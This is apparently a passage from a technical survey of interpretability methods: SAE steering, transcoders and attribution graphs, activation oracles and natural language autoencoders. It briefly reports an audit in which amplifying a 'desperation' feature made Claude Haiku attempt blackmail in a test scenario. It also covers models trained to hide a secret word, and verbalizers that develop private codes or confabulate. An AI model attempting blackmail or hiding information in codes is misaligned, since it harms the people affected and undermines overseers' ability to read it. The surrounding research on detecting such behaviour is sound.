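| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features using labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. The poor result for SAEs also depends on the feature labels, which a language model wrote. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

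Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that poor steering results come from the choice of features. They use the logit lens to list the words that a feature's dictionary direction favours. A feature has a high input score if it is active on those words, and a high output score if strengthening it makes the model more likely to write them. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

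*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretability, measured by the label score, with steering performance across 90 SAEs. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs.

They then selected features by how much strengthening them changed the probability of the model's most likely next word, regardless of what the features mean. Average steering scores on the three models rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, compared with 0.23–0.29 when they selected by output score. Among the selected features, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero.

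Wang and colleagues describe this improvement as 52.5% over the output score, but that number is the difference between two percentage gains, each measured against no selection. Compared directly, their scores are 13% to 41% higher. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which may account for some of the gain.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users of the Stack Exchange forums had given their posts, such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the feature that best predicted it. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features worked about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting. Prompting scores rose too, so the new concepts were probably easier. But easier concepts alone would not explain why SAE steering nearly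 caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for checking labels than for controlling a product.

### Why the results differ

In these studies, knowing when a feature is active is not enough to predict its effect. The findings differ on which features have an effect, partly because some experiments delete features and others steer with them. Tiwari and colleagues found that deleting the features most aligned with a probe changed few answers. Yet *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features close to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, and suggests adding them to those chosen by statistical rankings.

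Both results can be right. Deleting a feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a usual strength of 0.1 lowers the probe's score by only 0.09. Steering with the same feature at a strength of 5 raises the score by 4.5, because steering adds the direction whether or not the feature is normally active. Selecting features by their effect on the output improves steering almost by definition, and this improvement is not evidence that the model relies on those features in ordinary use.

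The studies also differ on how much good labels help with steering. Jørgensen and Hansen's features steered well even without the filter based on output scores, whereas Arad and colleagues found that features relevant to a concept often steer badly. The SAEs' sparsity may partly explain the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen mainly used SAEs with about 10 features active at a time. Wang and colleagues found the clearest link between interpretability and steering in their sparsest SAEs, with a correlation of 0.54 at about 50 active features and no correlation at 520 or more. However, Jørgensen and Hansen got similar results with less sparse SAEs, so their simpler concepts and better-matched labels may matter more.

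## Tracing how features produce other features

Deleting an SAE feature can show that it affects the model's answer, but not what produced the feature or which later features carried its effect to the output. To trace these steps, researchers build circuits, graphs whose nodes are features and whose edges estimate how much one feature raises or lowers another's activation.

Marks and colleagues built such graphs from SAE features and called them sparse feature circuits. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that they used these circuits to study subject-verb agreement, among other tasks. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value. The whole model scores 1, and a model with every feature at its average scores 0. According to the survey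 *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller than the ones that scored well, and had a faithfulness of only 0.21. A circuit small enough to interpret may therefore leave out most of what produces the behaviour.

The edges in these circuits are also approximations, because an MLP lies between the SAE features of one layer and those of the next. Suppose a neuron in that MLP computes $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the activations of two features, and replaces negative results with zero. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 has no effect when $x_2$ is 0, but raises the neuron's output by 1 when $x_2$ is 1. No single number describes the effect of one feature on another, because that effect depends on which other features are active.

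### From transcoders to a replacement model

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each of its features therefore describes a step the layer might perform (when the input contains one thing, add another), whereas an SAE feature describes something the activation contains. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) points out that in practice the two methods often find similar features, because both start by encoding an activation as a few active features. A transcoder just gives more weight to whatever its layer acts on.

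Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the version that most later work builds on, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over all the features up to that layer, where $z_k$ holds the strengths of the features at layer $k$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}$ the directions they add at layer $\ell$:

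$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, z_k .$$

Cross-layer transcoders make circuits shorter, because models often strengthen the same feature over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which cross-layer ones merged into features at the first layer.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

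Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction gives a replacement model, which makes its own predictions. Small errors in one layer change the input to the next, so the errors accumulate. To correct for this, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original model's run on that prompt and hold them fixed. They also add an error term equal to the MLP's output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. If an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 3, the error term is 2.

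The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly, but only because the error terms make up the difference, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. The error terms also stay constant when a researcher changes an earlier feature, although the parts of the MLP outputs that they stand for might have changed in response.

### Computing an edge

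With attention fixed and the MLPs replaced, features affect each other linearly, so one number can describe each connection on that prompt. The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\, J_\ell\, e_t ,$$

where $z_s$ is the source's strength, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the dictionary direction it adds at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ combines all the routes from source to target through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads.

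For example, suppose a feature with strength 4 adds (0.5, 0) at one layer and (0.25, 0.5) at the next, and a later feature at the same position reads the direction (1, 2). The dot products are 0.5 and 1.25, which sum to 1.75, so the edge weight is 4 × 1.75 = 7. If the first feature is at an earlier position, and the only route is an attention head that copies vectors unchanged with an attention weight of 0.5, the edge weight is 3.5.

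The resulting attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its value before the activation function. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

Such a graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that those into each node add up to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

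$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I .$$

Keeping only the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output removes roughly 90% of all nodes. The researchers then group similar features by hand, such as those that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.

### A rhyme planned in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one experiment, they gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

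The graph for "rabbit" suggested that the model finds candidate rhymes before it writes the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had edges to features for "rabbit" and "habit", which were already active on the line break. These had edges to features at the end of the line that promote the word "rabbit". The graph for the word "like" also included the "rabbit" features from the line break, which promoted features for comparisons. Those lead naturally to phrases such as "like a starving rabbit".

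If this is right, changing the planned word at the line break should change both the rhyme and the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model:

- Suppressing "rabbit" and adding a feature for "green" changed the probability of the last word, but only when they intervened at the line break. The same change at other tokens had no effect.
- Suppressing "rabbit" also replaced "like" with a word better suited to ending on "habit".
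- In 25 other poems, they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" and let the model write the whole line again. It ended with the added word 70% of the time, usually in a sentence built to fit it.

This is much stronger evidence of planning than decoding the rhyme early would be. A probe could predict the later output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that model needs no plan. Here, the interventions changed the intermediate words as the graph predicted. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

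They checked a graph of two-step recall in a similar way. On the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

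Some of the other checks are less informative than they look. To intervene on a cross-layer feature, Ameisen and colleagues compute altered MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and hold them fixed. Within that range, the direct effect of one feature on another is calculated in the same way as the edge between them, so it has to agree with the graph. If suppressing "Dallas" weakens "Texas", this may therefore confirm very little. Effects further along the path and the change in the answer are more informative, because they could have failed to appear.

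The interventions are also strong. Setting a feature to zero often changes too little, so the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value, and they often choose the range of layers where this has the largest effect. A successful intervention shows that the features can influence the answer in the expected direction, but not that the graph correctly measures the size of their influence when the model runs normally.

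### How well the replacement matches the original

Without the corrections, the largest replacement model for the 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. Fidelity can be much higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of Qwen3 0.6B on the paper's own prompts.

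Ameisen and colleagues also estimated how much of a graph the error terms account for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. In one example, a sentence about interviews with patent examiners, it was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for separate transcoders at each layer, so 39% of the influence came from errors even in the better graph. The completeness score is more lenient because it counts each important node's explained inputs even if the path behind them later reaches an error. It was 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for the separate transcoders.

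Error nodes can hide the whole mechanism when the text is unusual. When Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so Lindsey and colleagues could not trace why the model had refused. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes.

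The most relevant measure of fidelity is whether the local replacement model and the original model respond to changes in the same way. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature in the original model. Some of that agreement is guaranteed, for the reason given above. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in both models and compared the resulting shifts in activations. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Agreement became much worse over more layers, particularly in the size of the shifts, and larger dictionaries did not help. Long chains in a graph therefore need more checking than single links.

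### Matching outputs by a different route

An attribution graph first of all explains the transcoders it is built from, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, and it applies to the original model only if they are faithful to it. Matching outputs cannot establish this, because a transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs without working the way the layer does.

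*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can learn a different computation from the layer it is trained to imitate. The layer in this example computes the absolute value of each input separately. On random data, the transcoder learned the correct solution, with one feature for each input's positive values and one for its negative values. Olah then made about 5% of the training data copies of a single point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. With this data, the transcoder learned a feature that detects $p$ and outputs all of $p$, although the layer treats this point like any other.

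The transcoder memorises $p$ because of the sparsity penalty: memorising needs only one active feature on $p$, while the correct solution needs three. Suppose the memorised feature computes $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2$, replaces negative results with zero, and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. On $p$ it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first input falls to 0.9, the layer's output is (0.9, 1, 1), but this feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The transcoder therefore matches the layer exactly on the repeated point but misrepresents which inputs each output depends on.

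The difference is visible in the layer's Jacobian, which describes how each output responds to each input. Olah therefore penalised the transcoder when its Jacobian differed from the layer's. The memorised feature disappeared, although some others remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the note preliminary and warns that an exact match may be undesirable in a real model, where superposition makes the Jacobian noisy.

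Cross-layer transcoders have a further incentive to leave out steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small network that computes a Boolean function in two steps. The first layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and the second checks that both are true. The transcoder learned first-layer features that recognise whole combinations of inputs and write the final answer directly. It reproduced every output of the network, but its graph left out the second step.

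Skipping steps in this way incurs a relatively small penalty. The penalty for an active feature depends on the combined length of all its dictionary directions, so a feature that writes equally to four layers incurs about twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. In the Copenhagen example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this.

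Because of this bias, a missing intermediate step in a graph is weak evidence that the model skipped that step. The bias does not cast the same doubt on steps that do appear, such as Texas in the Dallas example, especially after a successful swap.

It is hard to test whether transcoders recover the right mechanism in a language model, because the mechanism is rarely known. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses a case where it is known. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons that promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones, with a boundary that shifts with the starting year.

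Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small, and the resulting replacement model predicted the same token as the original 59% of the time. Many of the most influential features looked relevant. One was active just before the larger years in lists of dates, including one in Roman numerals. But it promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promoted numbers from about 10 to 30.

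These features differ from the neurons, but many of them together could produce the right boundary, with each covering part of the range. Goodfire also selected them from the graph for 1711, which favours features suited to small numbers. The experiment therefore shows that a transcoder can divide a known computation differently from the model's neurons, but it does not show that the transcoder describes the wrong computation.

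*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 13 open transcoders. Some features closely matched a single MLP neuron in both what they read and what they wrote. In late layers, these accounted for about half of all feature activity. Only these features agreed well with the MLP's Jacobian and reappeared reliably when training started from different random weights. The other features often had clear meanings, but there is much less reason to think they correspond to separate steps in the MLP.

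### From one prompt to the model in general

An attribution graph that passes its tests shows that certain features contributed to one output on one prompt. It does not explain why attention moved information between tokens, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. When the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the correct option, but not how the model found that option.

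Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain a confident wrong answer, a researcher has to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive, but the graph doesn't show those features by default.

The same output can involve different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them.

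Sometimes a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on another. On 36 + 59, Haiku estimates the approximate size of the sum and separately works out its last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the year 1995. Replacing it with a feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence for a general addition step, but it came from a new experiment, not from the original graph.

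The rhyme-planning result has not carried over so well to other models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. On short prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model had a feature for "accountant" that led it to write "an" instead of "a". Deleting such features made "an" less likely. Strengthening them lost most of its effect when all other features were held fixed, so they work largely through later features, as the graph indicated. On couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom chose earlier words to lead up to it.

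### Similar labels, different effects

To describe a feature's role across many prompts, researchers can look at which later features it connects to. The dot product of one feature's dictionary directions with the direction another feature reads gives a connection strength, $V_{st}$, that does not depend on the prompt. But with millions of features sharing one residual stream, many strong connections join features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore weight each connection by how the two features behave on real text:

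$$V_{st}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_s z_t]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}.$$

If $V_{st}$ is 2 and the source has a strength of 3 whenever the target is active, the score is 6. If the source and target are never active together, the score is 0. Scoring connections this way removes irrelevant ones but also misses a feature that always prevents another from becoming active.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner used these scores in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) to distinguish features that look alike. When they asked a Claude model for the colour of grass, two "green" features were active on the same token. Both were active on similar texts and directly promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

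Their connections explained the difference. The feature that mattered led to features for naming colours, including one for writing the word "green". The other led to features for the hexadecimal codes that represent colours in software. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. So the model uses both features, but for different tasks.

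Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to change the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
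|---|---|
| Texts on which it is most active | 0.457 |
| Texts and top output words | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| Texts, top output words and downstream features | 0.355 |

With the usual descriptions, Opus did little better than chance. Downstream connections helped, but in a group of five, a score of 0.355 means the right feature still ranked between second and third on average. With only ten groups, the size of the improvement is also uncertain.

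The method could be useful in audits. Among several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, only one connected to features about acting on desperation rather than just discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model attempt blackmail in a test scenario, while strengthening the others did not.

### Describing features from weights alone

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe SAE features without using any text. They multiply the direction a feature reads by the model's token embeddings to see which input words should activate it, and apply the logit lens to its dictionary direction to see which output words it should promote. Two further products, with the query and key matrices of the next attention layer, indicate whether the feature affects what a token attends to or which other tokens attend to it.

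In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", though the exact share depends on thresholds the researchers chose. These features were most common in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly matched input words and those in late layers mostly matched output words, which suggests that the model shifts from recognising words to predicting them.

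To test the descriptions, Liu and Deng deleted 100 such features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and measured the change in the score of each feature's top word. For comparison, they deleted features of similar size that had no coherent group of words. The described features had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. Their median effect ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

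This test was fairly easy to pass, because removing a vector that points towards a word's output direction usually lowers that word's score, and Liu and Deng tested each feature on the prompt where it was most active. Cho and colleagues found far smaller effects when they deleted features for single words. The weights can therefore predict which word a feature affects, but not how much the effect matters on ordinary text.

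Most features in the Gemma models did not promote a coherent group of words, so labels based on words may miss what these features do. Liu and Deng found that features were most involved in attention in the middle layers. Their query and key measurements could help explain the attention patterns that attribution graphs hold fixed, but the measurements cover only the next layer and do not show where a head attends on a particular prompt.

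## Language models that describe activations in text

Probes give scores, lenses give words, and sparse autoencoders give features, all of which a person has to interpret. A language model can write the interpretation instead. It receives an activation as part of its input, then describes the activation in sentences or answers questions about it. A model used this way is called a verbalizer, and the model whose activations it describes is called the target.

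### From patching to trained oracles

The earliest verbalizers needed no special training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) copies an activation from one run of a model into another run, on a prompt that makes the model put it into words. For example, a researcher records the activation at the end of a phrase that refers to Paris, then inserts it into the prompt "The name of the city is" when running the model again. The framework also covers several older methods, including the logit lens, which amounts to copying the activation straight into the last layer. SelfIE (2024) works much like Patchscopes.

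LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced later in 2024, trains the verbalizer. They instructed a target model to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to answer questions about those activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", using the instruction to determine the correct answers.

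Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider range of tasks so that they could answer almost any question. They added yes/no questions about texts (is the sentiment positive?) and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations. The oracle's prompt has a placeholder token for each activation $v$. After the second layer, they add $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$, rescaled to the same length:

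$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

One test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, even though its training included no activations from fine-tuned models. The best other method that reads activations named it 4% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and rarely express doubt.

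### Reading the activation or guessing

A verbalizer can use its own knowledge to give a correct answer, so the answer may not reveal what the target represents. Suppose the target has just read "the Eiffel Tower" and a researcher asks the verbalizer which country the activation refers to. The answer "France" may come from the activation. But the activation also contains the words "Eiffel Tower", and a verbalizer that recovers those words can supply the country from its own knowledge, whether or not the target has represented France.

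Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked whether earlier tests could distinguish a verbalizer that learns about the target model from one that only recovers the input text. In these tests, verbalizers had to give facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama 3.1 8B, a LatentQA verbalizer was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. An ordinary copy of Llama, given the text but no activations, also scored 64%. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and gave the reconstruction to ordinary Llama, which again averaged 64%. The activations therefore contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to succeed on these tests without learning anything else about the target.

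To separate the two kinds of knowledge, they fine-tuned targets on biographies of fictional people, so that only the target knew the facts. In one version, each person's attributes suited their name. In a second, they shuffled the attributes, and in a third, both the people and the attributes were made up. These are the LatentQA verbalizer's scores, in percent:

| Biographies | Country | Favourite food | Favourite music |
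|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes suit the name | 72 | 19 | 33 |
| Attributes shuffled | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Names and attributes made up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The verbalizer did well only when it could guess from the name. Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, teaching made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. The verbalizer then gave those facts as answers 12–45% of the time, although the target's activations could not have contained them. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

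The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the activations may not have contained the facts in a usable form. On a larger version of the made-up data, a linear probe was right only 18–38% of the time, again with at most ten possible answers. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their oracles and got about 14% on open models, up from 5% without training, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Along with the secret-word result, this shows that oracles can report information that only the target has, but it doesn't help a user tell which answers contain such information.

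In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) wrote new training questions that ask about the second part of a model's written reasoning, given activations from the first part. They chose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. This and other changes made the oracles' answers more specific and reduced hallucinations, though hallucinations remained frequent.

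Bauer and colleagues also recommend asking the same question several times. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement. Agreement is weaker evidence when the verbalizer could be guessing from the text, because it may make the same guess every time.

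### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic removed this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is like a sparse autoencoder with English text in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths.

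It consists of two modified copies of the target. The verbalizer, $V$, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation $h$ in place of one token's embedding, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, $R$, has only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads the description without seeing $h$, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into a guess at $h$. Training minimises the average of

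$$\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2,$$

where every activation has been rescaled to length one.

Training from scratch doesn't work well, because an ordinary model has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start, in which they cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. Claude has only the text, so it writes summaries with some guesses about what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries. After the warm start, the FVE is usually 0.3–0.4.

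Reinforcement learning then improves both models. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor's error on each one determines its reward. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.7, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-start model keeps the text readable. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

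The descriptions also became more useful for predicting known facts about the text or the model's behaviour, though some gains were small. On a set of classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

### Why the loss does not require the truth

Suppose the activation is (1, 0) for texts about dogs and (0, 1) for texts about cats. If the verbalizer writes "a cake recipe" for every dog text and "a tax form" for every cat text, the reconstructor can learn to map each phrase to the exact activation. The reconstruction loss is zero, although every description is false. Only the warm start and the penalty push the verbalizer towards using words with their ordinary meanings.

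The loss also gives no extra weight to the information the model uses. In the two-number model from earlier, a description must convey both $a$ and $b$ to allow a perfect reconstruction, even though the model ignores $a$. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* therefore argues that a good reconstruction shows that a text identifies an activation, not that it explains what the activation does.

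Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that some true information earns no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of these, but the remaining two average to zero, just as all four do, so the reconstructor's best guess does not improve. They propose rewarding the verbalizer for narrowing the range of possible activations instead, and report that this limits the growth of false claims.

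An NLA trained on real text could in principle develop a private code like the one for dogs and cats. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code hidden in word choice or order. The tests can't exclude a code made of false statements, because a false description such as "a cake recipe" keeps its meaning through all three changes.

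Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in small NLAs trained on artificial stories whose contents are fully known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor relied on some false statements. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored those statements but still used the true ones, which suggests that the first pair had developed a private convention.

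Dingeto tested an NLA that Anthropic released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measuring the reconstruction again. The change made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But paraphrasing barely affected the score and hiding the content words ruined it, so the reconstruction seems to depend more on the general subject than on particular facts.

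### False claims in the descriptions

Researchers call the false claims in these descriptions confabulations. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the text explains that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly mentions an "actual full name" but gives the wrong name, first Kristopher Ellis and then Tracy Ellzell.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern for Opus 4.6. They had another model extract claims about the input text from the NLA's descriptions and check whether they were true. About 64% of claims about the general theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Many false claims were still related to the text. For example, the NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a real chronicle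 that the passage didn't mention.

Two other signs of a true claim were weaker. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed about the same with more training, even though true claims help the reconstruction more. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. They also tested the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic had released and found that 76–93% of claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. Yet another language model could use the same descriptions to pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the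 time, so a description can evidently be useful as a whole even when most of its claims are unreliable.

These rates cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows how often claims such as "the model suspects a test" are false, because there is no reference to check them against. Such claims could also be true even if nothing in the text supports them.

### Starting from false descriptions

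Lek and colleagues cite an experiment that tested how much the truth of an NLA's descriptions depends on the warm start. The researchers used Anthropic's code to train two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. One began with Claude's honest guesses, and the other with statements that the researchers asked Claude to make related to the text but entirely false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

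| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the reconstruction gap between the two NLAs, but it did not make the second one truthful, and it made the first less truthful. Two NLAs can therefore have almost the same FVE even though one makes about ten times as many true claims as the other.

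Training did remove text that didn't help reconstruction. In another run, each of Claude's summaries ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within 100 training steps, presumably because it was the same for every activation and so took up limited space without helping reconstruction. False statements that vary with the text can survive training because they carry information.

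The researchers offer two explanations for the high FVE. The first is that a few true statements account for most of it. The released NLAs write three paragraphs, the last of which is about the token itself (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). Earlier work found that removing this last paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two hardly affects it. Even when asked to lie, Claude almost always quoted the final words of the text correctly. An NLA trained with only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries reached an FVE of 0.67. If this explanation is right, much of an NLA's score comes from naming the current word, which a reader can already see.

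The second explanation is that the false statements follow a pattern. Claude was supposed to invent statements related to the text, so they probably differed systematically between a text about exercise and a text about libraries, and the reconstructor could have learned how they relate to the text. This would be a looser version of the cake-recipe code. Both explanations may be partly right, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

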